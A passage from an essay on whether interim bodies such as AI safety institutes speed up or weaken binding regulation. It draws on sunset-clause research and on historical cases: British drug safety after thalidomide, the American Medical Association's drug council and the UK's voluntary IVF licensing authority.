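There is little direct evidence that this has made any institute less critical. The interruption of British testing in September 2026 showed that access can disappear, but it followed a request from the White House, not a harsh report. A mild report is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have held something back or found little wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing an institute's reports on unreleased models with its reports on models that anyone can buy access to. If the institute were consistently tougher on similar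 faults in the second group, dependence would be a likely explanation.

Companies have something to lose as well, because the tests find vulnerabilities they want to fix, and a good result from an institute that never criticises anyone would be worth little to them. A legal right of access would free testers from the fear of losing it, but wouldn't make them fully independent, since even regulators with strong powers rely on companies to explain how their products work.

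### Anchoring

Suppose safety campaigners want a law requiring six weeks of testing before each release, and companies want no requirement. If the two sides split the difference, the law requires three weeks. Now suppose companies already test for one week voluntarily. If everyone treats that week as the least a law could require, the two sides bargain between one and six weeks, and the midpoint rises to three and a half. If one week becomes the most anyone can credibly demand, they bargain between zero and one, and the law requires half a week.

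The same norm can therefore raise or lower the eventual rule. Anchoring is when it lowers the rule, and an interim institution could make this more likely. Legislators can discount a company's claim that one week is enough as self-interested. But if the government's own experts have published a one-week procedure, companies can quote it, and campaigners have to explain why they know better. The experts may have chosen one week only because companies would not agree to more.

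Companies that expect a voluntary text to become law will also fight over the text. Shaffer and Pollack describe something similar at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that writes voluntary food standards. Once those standards could affect disputes under the World Trade Organization's binding rules, governments bargained over them more strategically, and the commission lost some of the flexibility that makes soft law attractive. An interim institution whose drafts are likely to become law may face the same pressure. Its text can then lose its strictest parts before legislators see it, as when drafters removed the proposed red lines from the EU's ethics guidelines for AI.

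Anchoring is the least well documented of the four mechanisms. Some American states passed the kind of light transparency laws that anchoring would produce, but a legislature that feared driving companies away might have passed the same laws without any voluntary norm to start from.

### Soft law against hard law

Voluntary norms can also weaken a law already in force, as Shaffer and Pollack's study of the dispute over genetically modified food shows. The World Trade Organization's binding agreement on food safety favoured the American position that import restrictions must rest on a scientific risk assessment. The European Union wanted more room for precaution, so it pressed the Codex commission to recognise the precautionary principle and "other legitimate factors" besides scientific risk assessment. It hoped this would influence how trade judges read the binding agreement.

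The United States used trade law to resist the precautionary principle. A trade panel hearing one dispute declined to decide whether the principle was part of customary international law. Shaffer and Pollack conclude that the binding rules became less predictable as a result. They think such clashes are most likely where several bodies deal with the same subject, because a government that dislikes one body's rules can promote different ones in another. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found a similar clash over humanitarian intervention, where non-binding statements obscured long-standing rules on the use of force.

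These cases don't show that soft law favours weak regulation. In the food dispute, the European Union used it to defend stricter rules that a binding agreement made harder to justify. Poorer countries also promoted non-binding declarations on public health to counter strict patent rules on medicines. Shaffer and Pollack don't think such conflicts are always regrettable, since they can make officials in one field consider concerns from another.

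Even where no AI-specific law exists, general law still applies, and an interim institution could weaken it. Under negligence law, a company may have to pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. King and Lenox point out that a member of a voluntary programme could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A developer whose model had been through a government institute's tests could try the same defence. A court could reject it, and the British institute's refusal to call any system safe should make it less convincing.

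### Industry programmes and government bodies

Most of this evidence concerns industries that regulated themselves. An AI safety institute answers to a government, so it may behave differently. The board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish, and antitrust rules limited the penalties it could impose. The association also had a reputation to protect, and it could do that by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution.

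Public status may not be enough, however. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that, on one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a federal regulator that could inspect plants and order shutdowns. An interim institution is more independent of industry than either body, but no regulator backs it.

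Voluntary programmes run by governments are a closer comparison, and researchers disagree about whether they work. In the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and half by 1995. Vidovic and colleagues list one study of 33/50 among those that found voluntary programmes effective, and another among those that found them ineffective. The comparison is imperfect because the agency already had legal powers over many of the same companies.

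*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) raises a different problem for the pessimists. It models agreements in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. In this model, such agreements can be weak tools that a government uses because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, whereas earlier models treated them as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Weak agreements and missing laws would then often appear together, even if no agreement had ever prevented a law.

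Ministers can set up an AI institute without legislation, which makes it attractive when a bill has little chance of passing. If a country has an institute but no AI law, the difficulty of passing a law may explain both. To show that the institute was to blame, a critic would have to find a bill that had enough support to pass before the institute existed and lost that support because of it.

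## The case that outside events and institutional design decide

The third view is that an interim institution has no built-in tendency to speed up oversight or entrench weak norms. Its supporters disagree about what matters instead. Some think disasters and changes of government decide when a law passes, and the institution affects only what the law contains. Others think the outcome depends on the institution's terms, such as whether it has an end date and what happens to a company that stops cooperating.

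### Openings after a crisis

The best-known account of policy timing is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the public mood and the make-up of the government change. A major new law becomes likely when all three line up, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the proposal that passes is usually one that specialists had already prepared.

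In these terms, an interim institution mainly develops proposals. Its staff can have a full set of testing methods ready and still wait twenty years for a parliament willing to adopt them. A country with no such institution may legislate within months of a disaster, though it will have less time to find out which rules work.

Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) cites Thomas Birkland's research on natural disasters in noting that legislatures often enact new policies soon after a risk becomes visible. The House bill on shutting down risky AI models, which followed a cyber incident, fits this pattern so far, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

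Gersen found little evidence on whether such laws are good or bad. People tend to overestimate a danger just after seeing vivid images of it, which puts pressure on legislators to do too much. But people may have underestimated the same danger until then, in which case ignoring their demands could cause more mistakes than acting on them. An institution could help with both errors by giving legislators an estimate of the risk made before the panic.

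Kingdon's account is easy to apply in hindsight. Most years contain some accident or scandal, so a historian who knows when a law passed can usually find an event shortly before it. A fairer test would start with the accidents and scandals and count how many led to no law.

Institutions sometimes influence these events. If a safety institute published a finding that an unreleased model could help a novice build a weapon, the report alone might create an opportunity to pass binding regulation, but sending the same finding privately to the developer would not.

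### The credible threat of legislation

Those who emphasize institutional design start with why companies cooperate. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to take part. The "shadow of hierarchy" in their title refers to this threat, since companies make voluntary agreements knowing that the state could impose rules instead.

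A simple inequality shows how the threat works. Let $V$ be what the voluntary measures cost a company, $L$ what a law would cost it, and $p$ the chance that its refusal to cooperate would bring the law about. If cooperation is enough to keep the law away, the company cooperates when

$$V < pL$$

Suppose the voluntary measures cost a company 20 and the law would cost it 100. If refusing the measures creates an even chance of a law, refusing costs 50 on average, so the company cooperates. If legislators lose interest and the chance falls to one in ten, refusing costs only 10 on average, and the company saves money by dropping the measures.

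Héritier and Eckert did find that, once the voluntary agreements had forestalled legislation, companies carried them out under little threat of it. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. The pessimists' worry that voluntary measures may not last is strongest at this stage.

An interim institution could help voluntary measures last if its terms kept the threat of legislation credible. For example, ministers could publish a draft bill at the outset and have the institution report each year on whether companies had kept their promises. Companies know that without a draft, ministers would need years to carry out that threat.

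Even a credible threat of legislation can fail. Niclas Meyer's paper, published by the London School of Economics, examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible, and public bodies had comparatively strong control over the private negotiations. The threat still did not have the effect that theory predicted, which Meyer calls puzzling. One limit of the inequality is that it treats an industry as a single company. When several companies have to agree on a common rule, each may hold out for the version that suits it best, however much they all dislike the alternative.

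### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a body or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen points out that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law ends if legislators do nothing, while the permanent one stays. This difference matters a great deal because passing legislation is difficult.

Gersen traces one argument for expiry clauses to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected the limit to force Congress to debate the army at least every two years and to give the opposition a regular chance to alert the public. In Kingdon's terms, an expiry date can open a policy window on schedule, even without a disaster.

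Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful when legislators are very unsure what to do. Legislators know more when they decide the second time, and a company that misled them the first time has to deal with them again. Congress has also used temporary laws as placeholders. In 1986, a stopgap measure made bankrupt companies keep paying their retired workers' medical benefits while Congress considered a lasting solution, and in 1988 Congress made the protection permanent.

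But an end date for an interim institution can pressure the wrong people. Suppose voluntary cooperation costs companies 20, the same duties would cost them 30 as law because they could no longer cut corners, and a stricter law would cost them 100. The companies' interests then depend on what happens if the legislature does not act by the deadline.

| If legislators do nothing | Cost to companies afterwards | Change from the interim period |
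|---|---|---|
| The institution closes and its norms lapse | 0 | −20 |
| The institution carries on | 20 | 0 |
| The voluntary duties become law | 30 | +10 |
| A stricter law takes effect | 100 | +80 |

If the institution closes and nothing replaces it, companies gain from a deadlock and have a reason to cause one. If a stricter law takes effect instead, they have good reason to negotiate before the deadline. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) makes a similar point with a model in which legislators' decision to renew a temporary policy depends on what permanent policy would apply without it, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that permanent policy.

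The draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years. If the override lapsed, the state laws would apply again, and companies that preferred a single national rule would have to make concessions to get one.

Expiry dates can also distort the results of the trials they are meant to allow. Gersen warns that companies may put off costly changes if they expect a rule to lapse. Legislators may then see little improvement and let the rule expire, even though a permanent version might have worked. He concludes that a temporary measure produces better information when it leaves time for outside research than when it tests how companies react. That favours creating a fixed-term institute to study models rather than regulating companies for a trial period.

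### Triggers

Legislators can write the lower rows of the table into law in advance by using a trigger, a provision that turns a voluntary duty into a legal one on a set date or when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could make testing before release compulsory for everyone as soon as one large developer skipped a test. A legal duty would then follow a refusal almost automatically, whether or not parliament was paying attention.

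Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, discuss the conditional sunset clause, which is similar to a trigger. Under such a clause, a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. They distinguish a version in which a good evaluation only permits the legislature to renew the law from one in which the law continues automatically. A trigger involves the same choice. The event may bring new rules into force, or it may only oblige a minister to consider them, in which case a reluctant minister can delay for a long time.

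Somebody also has to define the triggering event. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines the definitions and thresholds that decide which AI incidents authorities hear about. It tests a framework of eight criteria on ten documented incidents and variants of them, and identifies design patterns that explain why current frameworks systematically miss some incidents. A badly defined trigger would miss the same kinds of incidents. It might also do harm, because if nothing set it off, companies could cite that as proof that voluntary cooperation was working.

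### Publication, access and funding

A duty to publish supports the other terms, since nobody can invoke a trigger on evidence they haven't seen. It would also make campaigning for a law easier, as in the forestalling model. The duty needs a deadline, such as a set number of days after a model's release. Otherwise staff could hold back a bad report for as long as the company said it was working on a fix. Staff would still have to keep some details secret, including working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

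Companies may hand over less if they expect it to be published, so a duty to publish works best with guaranteed access. But a right of access that courts will enforce is a power to compel. It makes the institution partly a regulator, and creating it normally takes a statute. Ministers who set up an institute because they cannot pass a bill therefore cannot give it guaranteed access, the term that would help it most. They could refuse to buy AI services from companies that decline testing, although this would have little effect on a company with few government contracts.

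Funding raises a similar difficulty. If companies pay for an institution voluntarily, they can stop when they object to what it does. Tax money avoids this but leaves the institution dependent on ministers and legislators, who may take the companies' side. Gersen observes that annual appropriations, which cover about a third of the US federal budget, work much like temporary laws. By that reasoning, an American institute that relies on them would expire each year unless Congress renewed its funding. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be safer, because no single company could withdraw its share, but it too requires legislation.

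Companies can influence a public body without funding it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees on AI, found that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees' work and that the discussion largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI adoption. Rules about who sits on a committee and whom it hears from may matter as much as who funds it.

### Renewal by habit

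Expiry dates achieve little if legislators renew everything without reviewing it. Texas, which has one of the longest records of such reviews, has carried out 603 since 1977, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of reviews) and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work (about 9 per cent).

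These percentages understate how often bodies subject to abolition close, because Texas has reviewed some bodies more than once and others are exempt, including nine of the 12 in the 2024–25 round, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). Many of the surviving bodies presumably changed, since by the commission's own count 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

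An institution's work can continue after it closes. In 2025 the Texas legislature let the state's lottery commission expire and moved the lottery to the licensing department. *After the sunset* argues that even temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour after they lapse, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. An AI institute's test methods could likewise remain in use after the institute closes, for better or worse.

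Other states abandoned the procedure. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) that 36 states adopted sunset laws after Colorado passed the first in 1976. By 1989 these laws had ended 325 public bodies, but 12 of the states had repealed or suspended their laws. Florida abolished 90 bodies and created 104 new ones. A 2001 survey described in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) found that half of the 32 states that had tried sunset reviews had given them up. South Carolina stopped because the reviews cost far more than they saved.

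Federal advisory committees resemble interim institutions more closely, since they cannot compel anyone. Most end after two years unless the president or an agency renews them, or Congress has set another term. The Congressional Research Service (2016) found that the number of active committees stayed around 1,000 from year to year. That steady total could result from routine renewal or from new committees replacing old ones.

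Gersen's examples from Congress don't support a general rule. Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years but renewed most of the Patriot Act's expiring surveillance powers after intense debate. It also extended a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The tax credit shows that good information can be available without changing the outcome.

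An expiry date, or sunset clause, may also make a law easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres cite a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13 per cent of bills with sunset clauses passed, against 5 per cent of those without. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Fagan and Bilgel still estimated, using a model, that adding a sunset clause raised a bill's chances of passing by about 60 per cent on average.

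Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses, which give a law an end date, raise support for it. They showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance, with and without such clauses. The clauses did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal ones. The survey dates from 2019 and may not reflect how legislators respond. If they respond similarly, the value of an end date in an AI bill would depend on whose opposition it had to soften.

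### Four test questions

The three views lead to different expectations about four things that historians can look for in any case.

| Question | Optimistic view | Pessimistic view | Third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the law come sooner than it would have? | Yes | No, it came later or never | Only if a crisis, an election or a deadline created an opening |
| Was its content weaker or stronger than the interim norm? | At least as strong, with enforcement added | No stronger than companies had already accepted | It depended on the terms and on who held power at the time |
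| Who could refuse to cooperate? | Companies, but they came to want a law | Companies, so the norm stayed weak | It varied, and the results varied with it |
| What ended the interim period? | Legislators building on the institution's work | Often nothing | A disaster, a change of government or a clause in the founding terms |

To judge whether an interim institution brought a law sooner, we have to estimate what would have happened without the institution. The best evidence is again what happened to a bill that predated it. Timing alone is misleading when one event causes both the institution and the law, as the thalidomide disaster may have done in British medicines regulation.

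A law is often stronger than the earlier norm in some respects and weaker in others. It may add penalties, for example, while requiring less. Abbott and Snidal's three dimensions let a historian compare obligation, precision and delegation separately. Checking the norm's early drafts also helps, because a law that only matches a norm that was weakened during drafting is not much of a success.

Documents usually show who had a legal right to refuse, but that right may be of little use in practice. A company may be legally free to ignore a voluntary committee and still lose its customers if hospitals or insurers insist on the committee's approval. The committee then has considerable power that its founding terms don't mention.

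It is hard to establish why an interim period ended because the participants disagree. Ministers tend to credit careful preparation, while campaigners tend to credit the scandal they publicised. A fixed term, such as the single year Congress first gave its radio commission, is documented, but it doesn't explain why legislators abolished or kept a body.

### Forgotten institutions and unequal countries

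Historians are more likely to write about an advisory committee that became a famous regulator than about one that closed after six years. Suppose governments created 100 interim institutions and a binding law followed 20 of them within a decade. If historians wrote about all 20 successes but only five of the other 80, a reader would see 20 successes in 25 cases, a rate of 80 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent. Daniels describes a similar problem in research on how governments end policies, which consists mostly of studies of single cases that are unusual in some way.

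The countries that create these institutions also differ from those that don't. A government that worries about a technology is more likely both to set up an institute and to pass a law, so the two will tend to appear together even if the institute contributes nothing. But if governments choose voluntary arrangements when a law is out of reach, as in Lyon's model, the bias runs the other way and interim institutions will look like obstacles to legislation. American sunset laws raise a similar problem. Earlier research cited by Daniels found that states with less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt them, so a simple comparison of states would confuse the effects of the laws with those of the legislatures.

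Another problem is that most AI cases are unfinished. The first safety institutes are three years old. If interim periods typically last ten years, we can learn very little from the absence of a law so far.

A better study would follow every interim institution in a field, including the failures, for the same length of time from the year of its creation. It would then compare places with similar politics that faced the same event, where only some had an institution beforehand. American states are promising because they share a federal government and face the same AI companies, and several have had committees study the subject. But states also copy each other's laws, so a committee in one state may speed up legislation in another that never had one. A researcher would need to trace where the wording of each bill came from.

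## Medicines and fertility treatment

Supporters of interim institutions can most easily cite Britain's committee on new medicines. It had no legal powers, but drug companies followed its advice, and the later licensing law kept many of its methods. American doctors also judged new drugs through a voluntary system, but it took 33 years for a law to require evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. British fertility clinics had an openly temporary body, the Interim Licensing Authority. The four test questions have different answers in each case.

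### Thalidomide and the Dunlop committee

Between 1958 and 1961, British doctors widely prescribed thalidomide, a German sedative that its sellers promoted as safe for morning sickness. *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age* describes how the drug, taken in the first three months of pregnancy, could cause missing or shortened limbs and damage the child's eyes, ears and internal organs. Thalidomide left the British market in December 1961. According to Social Audit, a British research group, Labour's health spokesman, Richard Crossman, said in 1963 that a manufacturer could market any drug, "however inadequately tested", without satisfying an independent body.

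An independent body might not have stopped thalidomide. In his 1966 Spectator article *Living with Drugs*, John Rowan Wilson thought it very unlikely that any system of the time would have stopped it, because nobody was thinking about harm to the fetus. But the public wanted controls, and ministers asked a group of experts under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead what to do.

The majority proposed a voluntary scheme. Two members dissented, arguing that it would not meet the need and that the law required a general overhaul. The Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body, agreed with the dissenters, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. The government replied that it was already reviewing the law on drugs with a view to legislation, but that a bill on such a large subject would take time and safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963). A minister introducing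 the eventual bill in the House of Lords recalled that Cohen's group had wanted a statutory system to follow in time (Hansard, 1968).

The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964. Its chairman was Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, and its members were mostly practising doctors, who served unpaid. The industry's trade associations promised that their member companies would not test a new drug on patients or sell it without the committee's clearance.

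A company needed that clearance twice. It first submitted the drug's chemistry and the results of animal tests, and the committee decided whether trials on patients could begin. After the trials, the company submitted the results, and the committee decided whether the company could sell the drug. The second decision took less than three months on average, according to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970). The committee's small full-time staff included doctors, most of whom had worked in industry. If something in an application looked wrong, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting.

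Wilson reports that the committee formally rejected few drugs. A company that could not produce enough evidence usually withdrew its application. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how strict the committee was, and outsiders had little other information to judge by. The committee did not normally name the drugs submitted to it, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1972).

The committee's other task was to watch for side effects once a drug was in use. From 1964, doctors could report suspected reactions on a yellow card, and the Yellow Card scheme still exists. It also commented on new findings about drugs already on sale. When high doses of an ingredient in many contraceptive pills damaged rats' livers, the committee advised that the evidence was not strong enough to stop women taking the pill, but recommended long-term studies of liver function.

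Companies almost always kept their promise, judging by the lapses that officials noticed. According to Hansard, the health ministry traced only one lapse in the first weeks, involving two new formulations of a standard drug. By July 1965 the committee had found five drugs on sale without clearance, each from a different company. Hansard (1965) records that all five cases appeared to be misunderstandings. The committee later cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on the market.

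Any company could legally have refused to cooperate. Wilson thought companies complied because they knew the alternative was legislation, "the last thing they want". The Spectator gave the same explanation four years later. Both articles were by admirers of the scheme, but the explanation is plausible. The government had announced its legal review before the committee existed, which made the threat of legislation more credible than in most voluntary schemes.

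### The Medicines Act 1968

Presenting the Medicines Bill to the House of Commons in early 1968, the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, said that legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years" (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). By that reckoning, work on a law began before anyone knew what thalidomide did. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of hormone pregnancy tests, also finds that officials were quietly debating reform before the disaster made the subject public. So the committee did not put legislation on the agenda. After ministers accepted the voluntary scheme, the law took another five years to pass and about three more to take effect.

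The committee's success may have delayed legislation. In 1966 Wilson wrote that the minister had "spoken vaguely" about a wider law, and hoped the minister would not replace the committee with something more bureaucratic. In 1970, after the Act had passed, the Spectator was still asking, if the old system was flexible and efficient, "why monkey about with it?" Pessimists would expect a voluntary scheme that worked well to prompt such objections to replacing it.

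However, the committee itself asked for a statute. Its report for 1965 said that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it because companies cooperated, but that legislation should make the arrangements permanent. Optimists expect interim institutions to make this kind of request, though this committee was not struggling. The change of government in 1964 mattered too. According to The Spectator, which disliked the result, Robinson had attacked the voluntary scheme in opposition and felt bound to replace it once in office. Even so, his government did not publish its proposals until September 1967.

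It is therefore hard to say whether the committee sped up or delayed the law. The case that it improved the law is stronger. Robinson told the Commons that without the four years of experience, "it would have been a less good Bill". As a minister, he had reason to praise his own bill, but he had less reason to praise a scheme he had once opposed.

The Act was also stronger than the voluntary norm. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that companies now needed a certificate before a clinical trial and a licence before selling a new drug, and that the licensing authority had to consider efficacy as well as safety. The authority judged efficacy by weighing a drug's benefits against its harms, so a drug with serious side effects might get a licence for a grave disease but not for a trivial one. A drug did not have to outperform its rivals. Manufacturers and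 wholesalers also needed licences, and advertisements had to be consistent with the terms of the product's licence.

Binding decisions also required a procedure that could not be carried out by telephone. Ministers, as the licensing authority, had to consult an expert committee before refusing a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. If the committee was inclined to advise against a drug, it had to hear the company first. The company then had 28 days to ask for a second opinion from a new advisory body, the Medicines Commission. After a final refusal, the company had six weeks to go to the High Court, which could quash an unlawful decision but could not grant the licence itself.

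Robinson promised to keep the old system's flexibility, backed by the new powers. He planned to combine the expert committees' staff with the licensing staff, so that the people handling an application would know the experts' views. The old system's staff and methods carried over, and its chairman, Dunlop, became chairman of the Medicines Commission. The Committee on Safety of Medicines took over the advisory work on new drugs from the Committee on Safety of Drugs.

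The opposition did not dispute the bill's principle. Its spokesman, Maurice Macmillan, complained about inspectors' powers to enter premises and how much the bill left to ministers' discretion, but said he would vote for it if he had to.

The interim period ended because ministers carried out a plan they had announced before it began. Thalidomide had given urgency to both the plan and the committee.

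Some people later wanted the voluntary scheme back. Hartley and Maynard (1982), who had surveyed the effects of the regulations two years earlier, reported delays to clinical trials and discussed returning to an arrangement like Dunlop's. By the time their study appeared, the government had cut these delays substantially by exempting suitable trials from the certificate. An official review, *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), found signs of overload in the licensing office but concluded that the general principle had lasted well. Under that principle, officials took advice from independent experts, a practice carried over from the voluntary years, and reported to ministers.

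### Licences of right

The new tests applied to new products. Any medicine on sale in the 12 months before 1 September 1971 could get a licence of right, which let the company keep selling it for five years without proving that it was safe or effective. Exempting existing products from a new law's full tests in this way is called grandfathering. Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some families blamed for birth defects, was among the products that stayed in use.

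The government issued 36,000 of these licences according to an answer in Hansard (1978), or about 39,000 according to later answers in Hansard (1983) and Hansard (1989). Parliament had to debate a further bill in 1971 because of doubts about whether the original Act allowed fees for the licences (Hansard, 1971).

In 1974 ministers announced a review of all these products, to finish by the end of 1983. A new Committee on the Review of Medicines started work in 1975, in response to a European directive. In 1978 a minister thought the review was unlikely to meet this target, according to Hansard (1978). The government then worked towards a European deadline of 1990 and finished the review that year, 19 years after licensing began.

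Most of the licences ended without a scientific judgement. By July 1978, 14,000 had ended. Almost 11,000 of these lapsed after officials asked companies for more data, and companies let about 3,000 more expire. Officials believed that most of the products in the first group were no longer on sale or had never needed a licence, so the lapses don't show that requests for evidence drove thousands of dangerous drugs off the market. By then, formal action on grounds of safety or efficacy had completely removed only three products.

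In 1979 the reviewers added a faster check to pick out potentially hazardous products for early attention. By January 1980 they had checked about 4,500 products this way, and 19,500 licences still awaited full or partial review (Hansard, 1980).

By March 1989 the committee had reviewed about 3,360 products, allowed 3,205 to stay and removed about 160, or 5 per cent. At its rate of roughly 240 reviews a year, examining all 39,000 would have taken more than 160 years, so the review could finish in 1990 only because most of the licences had already ended. The 5 per cent probably understates the share of old products that were unsatisfactory, because it excludes those that companies withdrew themselves, which may well have included the weakest.

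The voluntary period was not clearly to blame for this backlog. A licensing law passed in 1963 would also have faced thousands of existing products, and Parliament would probably have let companies keep selling them. But the Dunlop committee vetted only new drugs, so it left its successors no systematic review of the old ones. The rule for licences of right also gave a drug the committee had cleared in 1968 the same licence as one nobody had ever examined.

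### The American doctors' council

In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's main association of doctors, created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge drugs. The council was private, so it was not an interim institution in the full sense, but it did similar work and had links to the government. *Letter from Chicago* (Simmons, 1905) listed 15 members, including Harvey Wiley, head of the federal Bureau of Chemistry, and Lyman Kebler. Kebler had run the bureau's drug laboratory since 1903, according to *Time Line*, a chronology of American drug regulation.

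The council's power came from advertising. A company that wanted to advertise in the AMA's journal had to submit evidence for its claims, and the council described the products it accepted in an annual book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. Puckner (1919) set out the council's ten rules in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future*. Among other things, a company had to disclose what the product contained, explain how a chemist could check this, and avoid exaggerated claims. The product also had to show promise as a treatment. Acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the council examined the product again.

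If the council objected to a product, it first gave the company a chance to fix the problem. It published a critical report only if the company could not or would not. Puckner, the council's secretary, admitted that this achieved little, because a report appeared once while the company kept advertising until doctors had forgotten the criticism. He estimated that companies spent thousands of dollars promoting bad products for every dollar spent on "rational medicine".

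A company could refuse to cooperate and still do business. A medical journal item, *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905), claimed that honest manufacturers welcomed the council. But when the AMA asked other journals to turn away advertisements for drugs the council had not approved, one called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable" in *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908). Companies could therefore still promote rejected products to doctors through other journals, as well as through sales representatives.

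The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade, but companies needed no approval before selling a drug, as Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States* (2024) explains. For strength and purity, the Act adopted the standards in two privately written reference books, the United States Pharmacopeia and the National Formulary. A company could depart from them if it said so on the label. Congress thus gave legal force to existing technical standards, as optimists would expect. But those standards covered a drug's contents, not its safety, and Congress left the council's kind of judgement to private bodies.

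In 1937, the Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Selling a toxic drug could hurt a company's reputation but was not illegal at the time, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. Federal inspectors could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

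The private system may have delayed this law. FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* credits it with controlling a substantial part of the market for more than half a century. Doctors who trusted the council's book had less reason to campaign for federal review, and their campaigning would have been influential.

Other explanations for the delay have better support. Wiley was preoccupied with food, which he thought did the public more harm than drugs, according to *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory*. When reform came up again in the 1930s, officials also wanted powers over cosmetics, advertising and factory inspections, as FDA's *Part II* explains. The bill's breadth drew many opponents. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year battle between interest groups, which the deaths of 1937 helped to end. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence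 of Regulation* (2007) uses the Act to examine the common claim that new regulation follows tragedies.

The council's members don't seem to have regarded it as an alternative to legislation. Puckner wrote that it "might safely disband" if a law could make companies sell medicines under properly descriptive names, but he thought such a law was out of the question in his generation. The council also lobbied Congress to reform the patent and trademark laws behind some of the worst abuses. In 1937, the AMA's laboratory identified the poison in the elixir. This fits Lyon's model, in which people settle for voluntary measures when a law is out of reach.

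The 1938 Act was stronger than the council's norm because no company could opt out of it, but it required evidence only of safety, while the council also wanted some promise of therapeutic value. The council's programme continued alongside the law until 1955.

### The Interim Licensing Authority

Louise Brown was born in Britain in July 1978, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Four years later, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and research on embryos. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license both.

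In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, which distributes public money for research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. They meant it to last until Parliament legislated, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue. Clinics and laboratories applied for licences, and members of the authority normally visited them before it decided. The authority cost £82,000 in its first year, according to Hansard (1986).

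The government kept its distance. Another entry in Hansard (1986) records that when an MP asked about the authority's first report, the health department replied that it had "noted with interest" the document. *IVF regulation*, a history by the present regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), says responsibility was "delegated" to the voluntary body. That makes the arrangement sound more official than it was, since the body's sponsors had set it up themselves.

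In this case the first binding law proposed was close to a ban. Enoch Powell, who had been health minister when the government accepted the plan for the Dunlop committee, introduced a bill to outlaw embryo research and make it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, but it failed because opponents made long speeches until time ran out. This account comes from Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, which reports a talk by Peter Braude, a doctor and embryo researcher who helped organise the lobbying against the bill.

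Scientists therefore had a strong interest in a law that permitted their work under licence, because without one a future Parliament might forbid it. So they were not forestalling legislation in the usual sense. The voluntary authority presumably helped by showing that licensing could work, although Braude gives more credit to briefings for MPs and delaying tactics in the chamber.

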